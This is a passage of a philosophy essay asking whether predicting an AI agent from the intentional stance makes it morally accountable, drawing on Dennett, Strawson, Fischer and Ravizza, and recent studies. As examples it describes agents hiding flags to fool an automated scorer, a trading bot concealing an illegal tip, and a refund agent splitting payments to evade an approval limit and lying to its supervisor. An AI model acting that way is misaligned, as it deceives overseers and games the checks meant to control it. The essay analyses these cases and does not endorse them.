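Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suggest in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such models may notice only that something is unusual. They repeated the injection test on open-weight models and added trials in which they left the model's internal activity unaltered but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had done better than chance at telling injections from normal trials, but they often reported these prompts as injected thoughts too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

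Singh and colleagues could not run this test on Claude, and they do not conclude that models cannot introspect. They point out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold. Such a program would reliably detect injections without having thoughts about its own thoughts.

Other results are harder to explain as a general sense that something is odd. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Its rate of detecting injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%, and it got better at identifying which of nine concepts they had injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with 71.2% of new concepts correctly named. But training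 may give a model a detector for this one task, which would not help it explain why it split a refund.

Predicting one's own behaviour is closer to what accountability requires. In a 2024 study described by Singh and colleagues, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than another model that had the same information about it. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that a model could succeed by simulating its own response. A person can likewise predict what she would order from a menu by imagining herself reading it, without consulting beliefs about her own tastes.

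Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people, too, often invent explanations for what they did, and nobody thinks that this excuses them in general. So models' mistakes about themselves are not enough to rule out accountability. The disagreement is more about what would count as introspection. On Dennett's 1976 definition, a model has beliefs about its own states if ascribing them helps to predict what it does. Singh and colleagues mean introspection in a stronger sense, and they argue that behaviour alone cannot establish it, because two different mechanisms can produce the same reports. If accountability requires introspection in their sense, an observer would have to examine the model's inner workings, and the intentional stance would not be enough.

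### Deception by AI agents

Dennett's lowest-order rule also helps with cases in which AI agents seem to deceive. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide the calculated flags from an automated scorer. To do this, they only had to believe that a flag in a transcript leads to a fail, even though hiding the flags looks like an attempt to give the scorer a false belief. They could treat the scorer as a mechanism, as the begging dog may treat its owner, and they would have been right, since the scorer they had in mind was a machine.

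Lies to people are better evidence of second-order thought, but they can also be explained in other ways. The trading bot that hides an illegal tip from its boss may be playing the dishonest trader that its prompt describes. The refund agent may have reproduced a pattern from its training data, which would include many stories about employees who lie to their supervisors.

Deception learned from examples can still involve second-order thought, since people also learn to lie from examples. The better evidence of such thought is how well the behaviour adapts to what the victim knows. The bird's trick is rigid, while a human liar usually changes her story when she learns that her listener has seen the records. Changing only what the supervisor knows, as in the test with the order numbers, would therefore be more informative than collecting more examples of successful lies.

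### Understanding minds without understanding wrongs

There are good reasons to think that accountability requires higher-order thought. When the supervisor blames the refund agent, she believes that it broke the limit and wants an explanation. An agent with no beliefs about what she believes and wants could not understand the blame. It could only learn, as a dog might, that certain acts lead to unpleasant consequences. Understanding a harm also often takes second-order thought. To understand why being hit matters to someone, an agent has to believe that the person is in pain or wants it to stop.

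The condition should require that an agent be able to think about beliefs and desires, not that it do so every time it acts. A driver who looks at her phone and hits a cyclist may not have been thinking about anyone's beliefs or desires. People still blame her, because she was able to consider what her driving could do to others and did not.

But a system could have this capacity without understanding that anything is morally wrong. Dennett described a trick for selling fake antique furniture, in which the forger drills a hole through the piece in a conspicuous place. An expert buyer will reason that nobody would drill such a hole without a purpose, so the piece must have been used in someone's home and must be genuine. To plan this, the forger has to understand the buyer's reasoning very well, but he does not have to see any objection to cheating her. People blame human forgers because they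 assume that an adult who understands other minds this well also understands why fraud is wrong. That assumption may not hold for an AI agent.

An agent with second-order volitions may still fail to recognise moral reasons, since Frankfurt did not require these volitions to express a moral view. A thief may want to be less easily moved by pity. The refund agent might want to be less hasty because haste makes its split payments easier to spot. It would then care which of its desires moved it and correctly judge what its supervisor believed, without seeing the shop assistant's lost wages as a reason to stop.

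## Why predicting an agent is different from blaming it

An observer could predict everything the refund agent does, including what it will tell its supervisor, and still have no good reason to blame it. This is an objection to premise 3, and improving the predictions would not resolve it.

Predicting and blaming are easy to confuse because "expect" can refer to either a prediction or a demand. A supervisor who expects that the agent will split a $340 refund to avoid the approval limit is making a prediction, which is wrong if the agent asks for approval instead. If she expects the agent to respect the limit, she is making a demand, and she can still hold the agent to it after the agent splits the refund.

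To blame an agent is to claim that it failed to meet a demand that applied to it and that it could have met. Predicting an agent successfully gives us reason to expect certain behaviour from it, but even a long record of correct predictions does not show that the demand applied to the agent or that the agent could have met it.

Correctly predicting what someone will do also does not excuse them for doing it. A manager who is certain that a clerk will steal from the till on Friday can leave marked notes there and still blame him when he takes them.

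### Strawson's two attitudes

Strawson contrasted the objective attitude, a detached attitude toward another person, with the participant attitude, which people take when they argue with, resent, thank or forgive one another. The objective attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson observed that you can fight or negotiate with someone you view wholly objectively, but you cannot quarrel or reason with them.

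We can take the intentional stance toward someone whether or not we hold them responsible. A nurse calming a delirious patient may work out what he believes and fears, and use this to keep him in bed. She treats him as an agent to predict what he will do, but she doesn't hold him responsible for it.

Strawson also separated two kinds of plea. Someone who says "He didn't know" or "he was pushed" is asking others not to resent a particular act, but still to treat the person as an ordinary participant. Someone who says "He's only a child" is asking them to suspend resentment of him more generally. If the shop had told the refund agent that the limit was $400, "it didn't know" would be a plea of the first kind, and would make sense only if the agent could be open to blame in other cases. "It's only a language model" is a plea of the second kind. A defender of the sufficiency claim has to rebut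 it, and successful predictions are not a rebuttal, because the person making the plea can accept all of them.

Taking the objective attitude toward an agent does not prove that blaming it would be wrong, either. Strawson noted that people sometimes take this attitude toward ordinary adults, out of curiosity, for reasons of policy, or to escape the strains of involvement. So an engineer who calmly debugs the refund agent has not shown that it is exempt from blame.

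### Dennett's personal stance

Dennett drew a similar distinction in "Mechanism and Responsibility" (1973), between the intentional stance and a personal or moral stance. According to Wilson's *Functionalism and Moral Personhood* (1984), people can consider something free, responsible and a proper object of moral commitment only when they take the moral stance. The moral stance presupposes the intentional stance, but people can take the intentional stance without it.

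It is less clear what would justify the further step of blaming an agent. Wilson quotes Dennett as saying that moral commitment is, like the intentional stance, "just a choice, relative to ends and desires and not provably right or wrong". In 1976, Dennett also endorsed the idea that treating something as a person to some extent makes it one. If blame needed no other justification, someone who resented a thermostat would be making an odd choice but not a mistake. Dennett's conditions of personhood rule out the thermostat, but he never said that meeting them was enough.

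Wilson objected that people's goals should not decide who belongs to the moral community. A robber who wants to stop a witness from interfering may treat him as a physical object and tie him up. On Wilson's reading of Dennett, the robber has not taken the intentional stance, so he does not meet a necessary condition for moral commitment to the witness. Wilson also pointed out that Dennett wanted psychology eventually to explain intelligence without assuming rationality. Psychologists who achieved this would no longer need the intentional stance, so they would have to give up moral commitment to everyone.

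These examples are mainly about what people owe to others, but similar ones apply to blame. If a manager deals with a dishonest clerk by fitting a better lock, the clerk is still to blame for his dishonesty.

Dennett has a good reply to the case of the robber. The witness remains an intentional system while the robber ties him up, because people can still predict him from the intentional stance, even if no one is doing so. But blaming an intentional system still needs a justification, which might come from the good effects of blaming or from some further fact about the agent.

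### A tiger and a psychopath

A ranger can predict what a tiger will do by supposing that it wants to eat and believes the deer has not noticed it. If the tiger kills a villager, people may fear it, hate it or shoot it, but they have no grounds for saying that it ignored a demand it should have met. Semler (2025) makes the same point in *On Artificial Moral Agency*: a lion performs an action when it kills its prey, but "killing is wrong" means nothing to it.

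The bare version of the sufficiency claim can accept this verdict, since a tiger does not represent killing as forbidden. A harder case is a psychopathic fraudster who knows that the law forbids what he does but doesn't care about his victims' losses. The police can predict whom he will approach next and what he will say. The bare version implies that he is accountable.

Semler disagrees, and distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A deontic moral agent can act wrongly, for which it needs mental states and moral concepts. A responsible moral agent is also accountable for what it does, for which it needs to respond to moral reasons and to understand why they matter. Semler places the psychopath in the former group. If this is right, premise 3 fails because it moves directly from acting wrongly to being accountable. (Semler thinks that existing AI systems are not even deontic moral agents,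 because they lack mental states.)

Philosophers who do blame psychopaths for their indifference also need more than successful prediction to justify blame. The tiger is indifferent to the villager too, but it is not a fitting target of resentment. These philosophers have to explain what the fraudster understands about his victims that the tiger does not, and then show that the refund agent understands it too.

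### Responding to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza offered an account of what must be added in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask about the mechanism that produced an action, such as ordinary deliberation, and whether it responds to reasons. They divide this capacity into two parts:

- **Receptivity** is the capacity to recognise reasons.
- **Reactivity** is the capacity to choose and act on the reasons one recognises.

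They require more receptivity than reactivity. The reasons the agent would recognise must form an understandable pattern, have some basis in reality, and include moral reasons. Reactivity can be weak. It is enough that, in some possible situation, the same mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent does otherwise for that reason. A clerk who sees good reasons to be honest but nearly always ignores them can therefore still be blamed.

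An engineer could test the refund agent by changing its reasons one at a time:

| What the engineer changes | What would suggest responsiveness to moral reasons |
|---|---|
| A split refund costs the shop assistant $5, $50 or $500 | The agent becomes more reluctant as the loss grows |
| The loss falls on the assistant or on nobody | The agent is more reluctant when the assistant would lose |
| Auditors do or do not check for split refunds | The agent avoids harming the assistant in both cases |
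| The customer needs the money for medicine tonight | The agent looks for a faster way to get approval |

If the agent stopped at a loss of $50 but not at $500, the reasons it recognised would not form an understandable pattern. If it always mentioned the assistant's loss and split the refund anyway, it might be receptive to reasons, but the engineer would still need a case in which it stopped because of the loss.

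This kind of test is easier to run on an AI agent than on a person. The engineer can return a copy of the agent to the moment before it split the refund, change one fact, and see what it does, which nobody can do with the human clerk.

Responding correctly to one reason may show less about an AI agent than about a person. Fischer and Ravizza thought that someone who can react to one sufficient reason can react to any other. This is plausible for ordinary adults, but developers could train a model to stop whenever a prompt mentions wages and not train it to respond similarly to other kinds of loss. An engineer checking for this would need to test the model on many different harms, described in many different ways.

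Semler argues that models do not recognise moral reasons as moral reasons. A robotic vacuum cleaner avoids bumping into people only in the way it avoids bumping into chairs. To make chatbots less offensive, developers ask people to rank answers and then train the model to produce answers that people would rank highly. In Semler's view, such a model tracks the raters' preferences, and it would produce sexist text if they had ranked sexist text highly. Semler compares the model to a man who avoids telling a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

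The comparison seems hasty. The man is thinking about the women's reaction when he decides not to tell the joke. The raters' preferences shaped the model during training, but that does not show that the model is trying to please them now. Many people would also have had worse values if their parents had praised worse behaviour. Semler replies that children later learn to reflect critically on moral principles. This requirement is reasonable, but it concerns what the model can do after training. An engineer could test it by finding cases in which the raters' preferences conflict with the moral reasons.

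An agent can respond to moral reasons without putting them into words. Semler discusses Huckleberry Finn, who thinks he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but protects him. Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck is responding to moral reasons even though he cannot identify them as moral. Semler accepts this but thinks Huck does not yet understand morality well enough to be responsible. If Arpaly is right, what the refund agent does when the facts change is better evidence of whether it responds to moral reasons than what it says about fairness.

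Fischer and Ravizza also required that the mechanism be the agent's own. People acquire ownership over time, by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets of other people's reactions. If someone implanted an agent's way of deciding yesterday, that agent might therefore not be accountable, even if it responds to reasons in the same way as an agent that is. An observer who knew only their present behaviour could not tell which one was accountable.

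### Conditions that come from corporate responsibility

Philip Pettit asked what would make a company, as distinct from its employees, fit to be held responsible. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), adapts conditions from Pettit's work and from a book that they wrote together, and applies them to AI systems:

- **Moral agency.** It can judge which of its options are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgments.
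- **Knowledge.** It has the information it needs to make those judgments, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control.** It has the control it needs to choose between its options.

List treats these conditions as necessary and sufficient, perhaps after some adjustment. As in his work on free will, he denies that intentional agency is enough.

Each condition gives a different reason the refund agent might be excused. If nobody had told it that split refunds came out of the assistant's wages, and it had no way to find out, it would lack the knowledge to be responsible for her loss. If the shop's software automatically divided every large payment, the agent would lack control. If the agent knew about the wages and could have waited for approval, the only remaining doubt would be whether it is a moral agent.

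List argues that well-organised companies can meet that condition because they have procedures for deciding what is permissible and for acting on the result. Many have ethics committees or compliance departments. Pettit calls such a company "conversable", which means people can challenge its conduct with reasons and get a justification in return, as they cannot with a hurricane or a tiger.

A company may be conversable only because its employees are, and an AI system has no human members to make it conversable. List replied that different mechanisms could make different things conversable. He saw no obstacle in principle to a conversable AI system, but he did not claim that any existed in 2021.

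Language models can now easily hold conversations about what they have done. But List's condition also requires the agent to respond appropriately to its judgments. If the supervisor explains why the limit matters, and the refund agent agrees and apologises but then splits the next refund, it has not responded appropriately.

An agent can also be too easy to persuade. Semler cites a 2023 experiment by Wang, Yue and Sun in which language models often gave up correct answers when users objected with invalid arguments. These models are old, but an agent that yields to good and bad arguments alike is not responding to reasons.

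### Whose commitments they are

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models cannot be responsible because they have no commitments of their own. Someone who promises to return a book takes on a commitment that she can later keep, break or disown. To do this, she needs thoughts that have meaning for her and the ability to regard her actions as her own, and Keshet argues that language models lack both.

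Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean that a thought is about something. Keshet distinguishes intrinsic from derived intentionality. When a person thinks she sees a dog in a yard, her thought has intrinsic intentionality. It means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer reading of 22°C has derived intentionality, since it is about the temperature only because people use it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, but it is not mistaken. On this view, the refund agent's false reply to its supervisor is more like a wrong reading than a lie.

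He replies that the intentional stance explains how people model a system and predict its behavior. Treating the system as if it had beliefs does not make those beliefs mean anything to it.

Keshet bases his view of language models on how they work. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a sampling procedure usually picks one at random. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and Keshet is right that this variation is not choice. But he also accepts that free will does not require indeterminism, so the randomness cannot show that models lack free will. His case depends on the claim that the calculation produces only statistical patterns and does not involve weighing reasons.

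He supports this claim by describing training as predicting text that humans wrote, and says that models do not sample their own outputs until training is over. That describes only part of training. Semler explains that when developers train a model on people's rankings, the model produces text and learns from the resulting rewards. This weakens an argument based on how models learn, though it does not show that the model weighs reasons.

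Dennett rejected the kind of premise that Keshet relies on. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he imagined someone who wants to survive until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect her frozen body. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots, and it may come to pursue goals that she never considered. Dennett thought that if the robot's states have only derived meaning because she built it to serve her purposes, then ours do too. He borrowed the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea that our bodies are survival machines that natural selection designed to preserve genes.

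A critic might argue that natural selection has no purposes and interprets nothing, so it cannot give human thoughts meaning the way people give meaning to a thermometer. But then a process without understanding can produce something whose thoughts have meaning to itself, and the critic would need another reason to deny that training can do the same for a language model. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis.

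Dennett's reply works fairly well against the claim that machines cannot have real beliefs. It gives much less support to the claim that the intentional stance is enough for moral accountability, because natural selection also produced the tiger. If the tiger's intentionality has the same source as ours and the tiger is still not accountable, accountability must depend on something else.

Keshet's requirement that an agent regard its actions as its own is more useful here. He says that a model may tell one user that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two answers or treat either as binding. People contradict themselves too, but others can point this out and ask which view they stand by. Researchers could do the same with a model and check whether its answer affects what it does later.

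### A test for commitment

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes a more general behavioural test. He agrees that accountability depends on commitments, but he thinks observers can identify a system's commitments without first identifying its beliefs. Being committed to a rule is different from being disposed to follow it. A committed person may break the rule, but she is prepared to criticise herself or accept criticism, and to try to do better.

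The experimenter chooses a goal, such as keeping to the refund limit, and then changes the system's constraints, meaning any facts about it that impair its performance, such as limited time or memory. The system has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity for the goal if it changes its strategy whenever the old one is no longer the best one possible under its constraints. He argues that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for a commitment to the goal.

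For example, the engineer could give the refund agent much less time for each customer. An agent strongly committed to the limit might respond by asking for approval at the start of a conversation. She could also erase part of its memory, or have a customer falsely claim that the supervisor had already agreed. If the agent kept to the limit until approval took a whole day and then began splitting refunds, she would have found a delay long enough to overcome its commitment.

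Fleig-Goldstein uses such bounds to compare commitments. One vegan eats meat when she is very hungry and nothing else is available, while another does so only when she is starving on a desert island. The second vegan has the stronger commitment because she would eat meat in only some of the situations where the first would. But if one person gives in only to hunger and another only to social embarrassment, neither commitment is stronger.

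Fleig-Goldstein concludes that current language models have genuine but limited commitments. If a user told GPT-3 that 3 + 3 was 7, it might apologise and agree. GPT-4 held to the correct answer, which he takes as a sign of commitment to rational norms. However, some image generators he discusses drew an elephant when a user asked for a room without one, apologised, and then drew another elephant. These examples are not controlled experiments, and holding to correct arithmetic is quite different from respecting other people's interests.

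The test also detects commitments to goals unrelated to morality. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system with a meta-reflective capacity for winning at chess is committed to winning at chess. An agent that found a new way around the refund limit each time the shop blocked the old one would show a strong commitment to evading the limit. An agent that always respected the limit might be committed only to avoiding detection. To find out, the engineer would have to make the agent confident that nobody was checking. Fleig-Goldstein makes a similar point with Plato's story of the Ring of Gyges, whose wearer can do wrong without getting caught.

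Fleig-Goldstein thinks an agent must have a sufficiently strong commitment to the relevant norms to be accountable. Dogs have commitments on this account too, but he thinks those commitments are generally too weak for moral responsibility. A dog that has learned not to take food from the table tends to take it when the temptation grows or the punishment stops.

Someone then has to decide what counts as sufficiently strong. Fleig-Goldstein sorts failures by the constraints that cause them. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is dangerously overtaking her has an excuse. If she misses it because she is upset about work, she deserves a ticket but can keep her licence. If she repeatedly drives drunk, she should lose her licence. He suggests that the most important factor is how far the person could reasonably have removed the constraint. He thinks people will need new lists of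 this kind for AI systems, because models fail in ways that humans do not.

Behavioural experiments can show which constraint caused the refund agent to break the limit. They cannot settle whether that constraint excuses it.

### Moral reasons or surface cues

Recent research separates moral performance (giving morally acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for the right reasons). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes this distinction from work by Haas and colleagues, who warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

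Many tests make the morally important facts obvious. For *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and their co-authors wrote new scenarios that hid these facts among irrelevant details. Several language models were significantly worse than humans at finding them, reversing the result of the researchers' first experiment.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) is more favourable about models' moral reasoning. It suggests that open-ended questions do not show everything a model can do, and that the human-written marking schemes in earlier tests miss some reasonable answers. When frontier models wrote their own marking schemes, they included 83–89% of the considerations in the human ones and listed at least 2.26 times as many distinct considerations.

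These results are compatible. A model that lists moral considerations well when asked may overlook them otherwise, and the models that Kilov and colleagues tested were also older. The refund agent would have to notice these considerations without being asked, because a customer who wants $340 back will not tell it to consider the shop assistant's wages. A long list of considerations also does not show that the agent weighs them correctly or acts on the result.

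Looking inside models does not immediately settle the matter. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on incomplete sentences such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". In every model, copying the output of certain components from one version of a sentence into another could change the moral answer. But such a component might be responding to the moral content, to any judgment about what is good or bad, or just to the word "morally", so the researchers also tested each sentence without that word.

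*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the research, treats models' failures as evidence against robust moral competence, even though their answers sometimes seem appropriate or persuasive. That is a fair reading for now, but the failures are evidence about current models, not AI agents in general. Most of this research tests what models write about moral cases. For accountability, it would be more useful to know whether an agent changes what it does mid-task when it learns that someone will be hurt.

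### What is left of the moral version

The moral version of the sufficiency claim, which requires responsiveness to moral reasons, is more defensible than the bare version because observers can test for much of what these philosophers want to add. They can vary the reasons a system is given, challenge it in conversation, or see whether it keeps its commitments under pressure.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks no such test could be enough. He argues that undertaking a commitment means holding a position in a practice where people assess one another, demand justifications and impose sanctions. In his view, language models hold no such position, and improving their abilities would not give them one. He leaves open whether future institutions could give them one.

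This seems right about some commitments, since nobody can be bound by a contract where no practice of making contracts exists. It is less convincing about blame in general. Suppose a society refuses to let a group of people make promises, testify or demand explanations. If a member of that group pushes a child into a river for fun, he can still deserve blame, because he could see why he shouldn't do it.

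Even if behavioural tests are enough to find the relevant capacities, the moral version still needs a moral premise. Watching someone drive can show an examiner whether he drives safely, but not that only safe drivers should have licences. Similarly, an observer may establish that the refund agent can respond to moral reasons and failed to do so, but she still has to defend the claim that this makes it fair to blame the agent.

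A defender can reasonably replace premise 3 with that claim, but then being predictable would no longer be what makes an agent accountable.

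## Accountability justified by its effects or adopted as a fiction

A defender of the intentional stance might look for the missing moral premise in the effects of blame. People tend to behave better when others hold them accountable. If these effects justify the practice, it may make sense to hold accountable anything whose conduct would improve as a result, and the intentional stance is a good way to find such things. Alternatively, the defender could stop claiming that AI agents really are accountable and propose that people treat them as accountable within an openly declared fiction.

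### Dennett on the point of punishment

Dennett justified blame by its effects in *Elbow Room* (1984). Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, explains that Dennett began with criminal punishment because it is the most explicit way of holding people responsible. In his view, most adults are rational enough for the threat of punishment to deter them, but not good enough to behave well without it. Such threats therefore reduce wrongdoing, and people who respond to them share in the benefits of cooperation. Dennett called the practice "the best game in town" for reducing wrongdoing with tolerable drawbacks.

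Many philosophers believe instead in basic desert, the view that a wrongdoer deserves blame just because she did wrong and understood that it was wrong, whatever the effects of blaming her. Dennett didn't think people needed to work out how far a wrongdoer had made herself who she was. By holding her responsible, within limits, they get more responsible behaviour.

On Dennett's view, predicting an agent is directly relevant to holding it accountable. Suppose the refund agent wants to settle complaints quickly and believes that if it splits another refund, the shop will make it wait a day for approval of every payment. An observer taking the intentional stance should expect it to stop splitting refunds. In general, a rational agent takes account of any sanction that it knows about and that would frustrate its goals. So if taking the stance lets us predict an agent well, that is some evidence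 that sanctions would work on it, provided it has something to lose.

But threats do not always work. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face responded to the threat of a failing mark by looking for ways to fool the scorer. A rational agent may find it easier to hide what it did than to obey.

Dennett also required self-control. In *Just Deserts* (2021), his debate with Dennett, the philosopher Gregg Caruso argues that luck undermines desert because people don't choose their upbringing or their society, and the skills they use to overcome bad luck are also a product of luck. Dennett replies that people with normal intelligence can look for the flaws that result from their luck and plan around them. For example, they can take their medication, avoid temptation and stay off the road when black ice is forecast. He thinks that people who lack this ability, through no fault of their own,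 do not have free will.

The refund agent's dispositions all came from its developers and their data, so Caruso's argument applies to it at least as strongly as to a person. Dennett would ask what the agent can do about those dispositions now. If it found a way to keep its haste from making it exceed the limit, it would show a little of the self-control he describes. Many intentional systems could not do this, so even Dennett's view does not support the claim that being an intentional system is enough by itself for moral accountability.

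### Blame as moral education

R. Jay Wallace objected that views like Dennett's reduce blame to a system of incentives. Manuel Vargas (2013) and Victoria McGeer have since defended accounts that still justify blame by its effects, but they emphasize that resentment and gratitude make people more sensitive to moral reasons. For example, a clerk whose shortcut cost a colleague some of her wages may learn to avoid her anger, but he may also learn from it to notice when his shortcuts cost other people money.

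McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, compares two common ways of understanding responsibility. In one view, being responsible is like being fashionable, because a community's norms decide which features count. In the other, it is more like being red, since people notice red things because of the kind of eyes they have, but the surfaces would have the same properties if nobody looked. McGeer proposes that the reactive attitudes help build and maintain the capacities that make someone responsible.

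Her account removes one reason for excluding AI agents. If adults also need other people's reactions to stay responsive to moral reasons, an agent is not disqualified just because it needs reminding. But the reminders have to affect it in the right way. A dog may stop taking sausages from the table after its owner scolds it. If improved conduct were enough, the dog and almost any other trainable pet would be accountable.

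McGeer's condition for responsibility helps exclude the dog. As *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* (2023) quotes it, a responsible agent must be susceptible to the reactive attitudes "experienced as a form of moral address". The dog finds the scolding unpleasant, but presumably does not take it as a claim about how it ought to treat its owner. If "experienced" means consciously felt, the intentional stance cannot show that the refund agent meets the condition. But if it means only that the agent treats criticism as a claim about what it owes others, an observer can test for this, much as she would test the moral version of the argument.

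Gogoshin doubts that blame reliably teaches moral reasons even to people. Drivers may keep to the speed limit to avoid a fine, without thinking about whom they might hit. Someone who is often blamed may come to care more about avoiding censure than about avoiding harm. Gogoshin also cites work by Hanna Pickard and others suggesting that blame can make it harder for people who misuse drugs to change. If so, McGeer and Vargas may be describing blame at its best. Anyone who relies on their accounts to justify blaming AI agents would need evidence that blame has the same effects on those agents.

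### Criticism, stored corrections and retraining

An AI agent that changes its conduct when someone criticises it seems to qualify for accountability on all these views. But some ways of changing an AI agent's conduct look more like repair than blame.

Suppose the supervisor discovers the split refund while the agent is still dealing with the customer. She tells it that the limit covers the whole order, and that the shop assistant will lose $140 in wages. The agent then handles the customer's other complaints without splitting any payments. It acts differently because the text it is working from now includes her objection. Its weights, the numbers developers adjust during training, have not changed.

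This is quite close to holding a clerk accountable. The supervisor gives the agent a reason, and the agent can question or dispute it. She can check whether the reason made the difference by giving a copy of the agent a bad reason, such as that nobody should split refunds on a Tuesday. If the copy stops splitting refunds just as readily, the agent is probably yielding to whoever objects.

The effect of her criticism may end with the conversation. Developers can make it last by giving the agent a memory, often a file that other software adds to the model's input at the start of later tasks. An engineer who writes "maximum $200 per order" in that file is only changing the agent's instructions, as the shop might update a staff handbook.

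The case is different if the agent writes the note itself after talking to the supervisor, and records why the limit matters. Suppose it later refuses to pay half of a refund in cash and half in vouchers, because the assistant would still lose money. There was nothing about vouchers in the note, so the agent seems to have learned from the criticism, a little like a forgetful clerk who keeps a diary of his mistakes.

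But an engineer could replace the note with one that recommends splitting refunds, and the agent might follow it just as readily. New runs of the agent would also read about a payment they did not make, so for them the note is closer to a warning about a predecessor's mistake than to criticism of their own conduct.

Engineers could also retrain the model, for example by having it handle thousands of invented complaints and rewarding it for asking for approval, which would gradually change its weights. Nobody would need to tell the model what it had done wrong, and it could not resist the change by pointing out a flaw in their reasoning. The change would affect every copy that used the new weights, including copies that would never have split a refund.

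The engineers are repairing the model, and they take what Strawson calls the objective attitude toward it. The results may be excellent, but the engineers have not held the model accountable, just as a doctor who treats a bad-tempered patient's thyroid has not held the patient accountable.

The distinction between education and repair is not perfectly sharp. Parents praise and scold small children who do not yet understand the reasons, and this affects what the children later care about. Retraining might similarly make a model better at recognising moral reasons, so that criticising it in future would make more sense. But retraining would not hold the model accountable for the refund it had already split.

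The comparison raises a problem for anyone who justifies blame only by its effects. Retraining can have longer-lasting effects than criticism and reach more copies of the agent, so if improved conduct is all that matters, the shop should often retrain the agent instead of blaming it. Blame may be the best available way to improve people's conduct partly because nobody can retrain them in this way.

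### Gogoshin and Tigard on what blame is for

Gogoshin reaches a similar conclusion by asking what people gain from holding one another responsible. Two benefits seem to underlie most of the others. The practice encourages responsible behaviour, which prevents harm, and it gets wrongdoers to apologise and repair the harm they have done. Both help people trust one another and cooperate.

Many people worry that society will lose these benefits when AI agents cause harm and nobody is to blame. Gogoshin replies that blame often fails to provide them anyway. People can demand an apology, for example, but not genuine remorse. They can also prevent harm by testing an AI system until they know how often it fails, restricting where it is used, and deploying it only with the informed consent of the people it affects. When it does go wrong, "AIs, unlike humans, can be readily reformed".

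Gogoshin borrows an example from the philosopher Bruce Waller, who rejects moral responsibility altogether. By his account, Toyota once blamed defects on individual workers and fired them. Workers hid small problems until they became large, and the company's cars became notorious for poor workmanship. Toyota later treated finding a problem as useful and looked for causes in the whole system, and quality improved greatly. Waller says a similar change sharply reduced errors in air traffic control.

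This might also apply to AI agents, such as the refund agent that lied to its supervisor. If engineers penalised it in training whenever it admitted to splitting a refund, they might teach it to hide split refunds better. But Waller's examples are about people, who fear for their jobs and reputations, so they are only weak evidence about AI agents. Toyota also changed several things at once, so the improvement may not have come mainly from dropping blame.

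Someone might reply that people should blame AI agents anyway if blaming them does some good. Gogoshin answers that holding AI agents responsible would have no effect because nobody can do so legitimately. This does not follow, because the refund agent may change its behaviour when the supervisor criticises it, even if it does not deserve the criticism. Gogoshin's better answer is that people can get the same benefits without blame.

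Daniel Tigard is more willing to extend the practice to machines. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), he argues that people already hold one another responsible in several ways and can adapt some of these for AI systems. He discusses sanctions, which he thinks are less likely to work on a system more intelligent than humans, and "bottom-up" moral development, in which a system learns from experience. On this approach, some retraining might count as holding a machine responsible.

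Tigard acknowledges that his mechanisms differ from the more robust kinds of responsibility that people ascribe to one another. In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), a reply to a critic, he says AI systems are not similar enough to us to be candidates for those kinds. He thinks responsibility belongs mainly to the human moral community, even though artificial agents now take part in it.

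Gogoshin and Tigard therefore disagree less about AI agents than about what to do with the practice. Tigard wants to extend it to them, and Gogoshin wants to replace much of it. Neither thinks the refund agent can deserve blame the way the clerk can.

### Whether the appeal to effects loses desert

Caruso and Pereboom, in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, describe holding people responsible as a practice that looks both backward and forward. Desert is the core of the backward-looking part. Critics argue that justifying blame by its effects loses this part and may lead to blaming the innocent. Suppose faulty payment software split the refund, and the agent had nothing to do with it. Criticising the agent might still make it more careful with the next customer. If only the effects mattered, the supervisor would have a reason to blame it for something it hadn't done. Tigard allows in his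 notes that such accounts may not properly distinguish wrongdoers from others.

Dennett can reply that good effects justify the practice as a whole, not each act of blame. In his debate with Caruso, he imagines a tennis player who loses to a weaker opponent because she trips over a turtle on the court. The weaker player still wins. People may have adopted the rules of tennis for their good effects, but officials apply them without asking which result would do the most good. A community could similarly adopt a rule against blaming anyone for what they did not do. Caruso calls Dennett's position "a forward-looking justification of backward-looking desert".

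This is a good reply that keeps much of what people ordinarily mean by desert, though not basic desert, which Dennett never wanted. McGeer tries to keep more, and says her account defends the claim that responsible agents genuinely deserve to be treated as responsible.

The reply gives less support to the claim that the intentional stance is enough. If the overall effects of a practice justify it, whether to include AI agents depends on whether people would do better by blaming them than by testing, restricting and retraining them. The answer might differ for two equally predictable agents. A shop might have good reason to rely on criticism if it could not retrain its refund agent, but might not if it could retrain a similar agent overnight.

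### Accountability within a fiction

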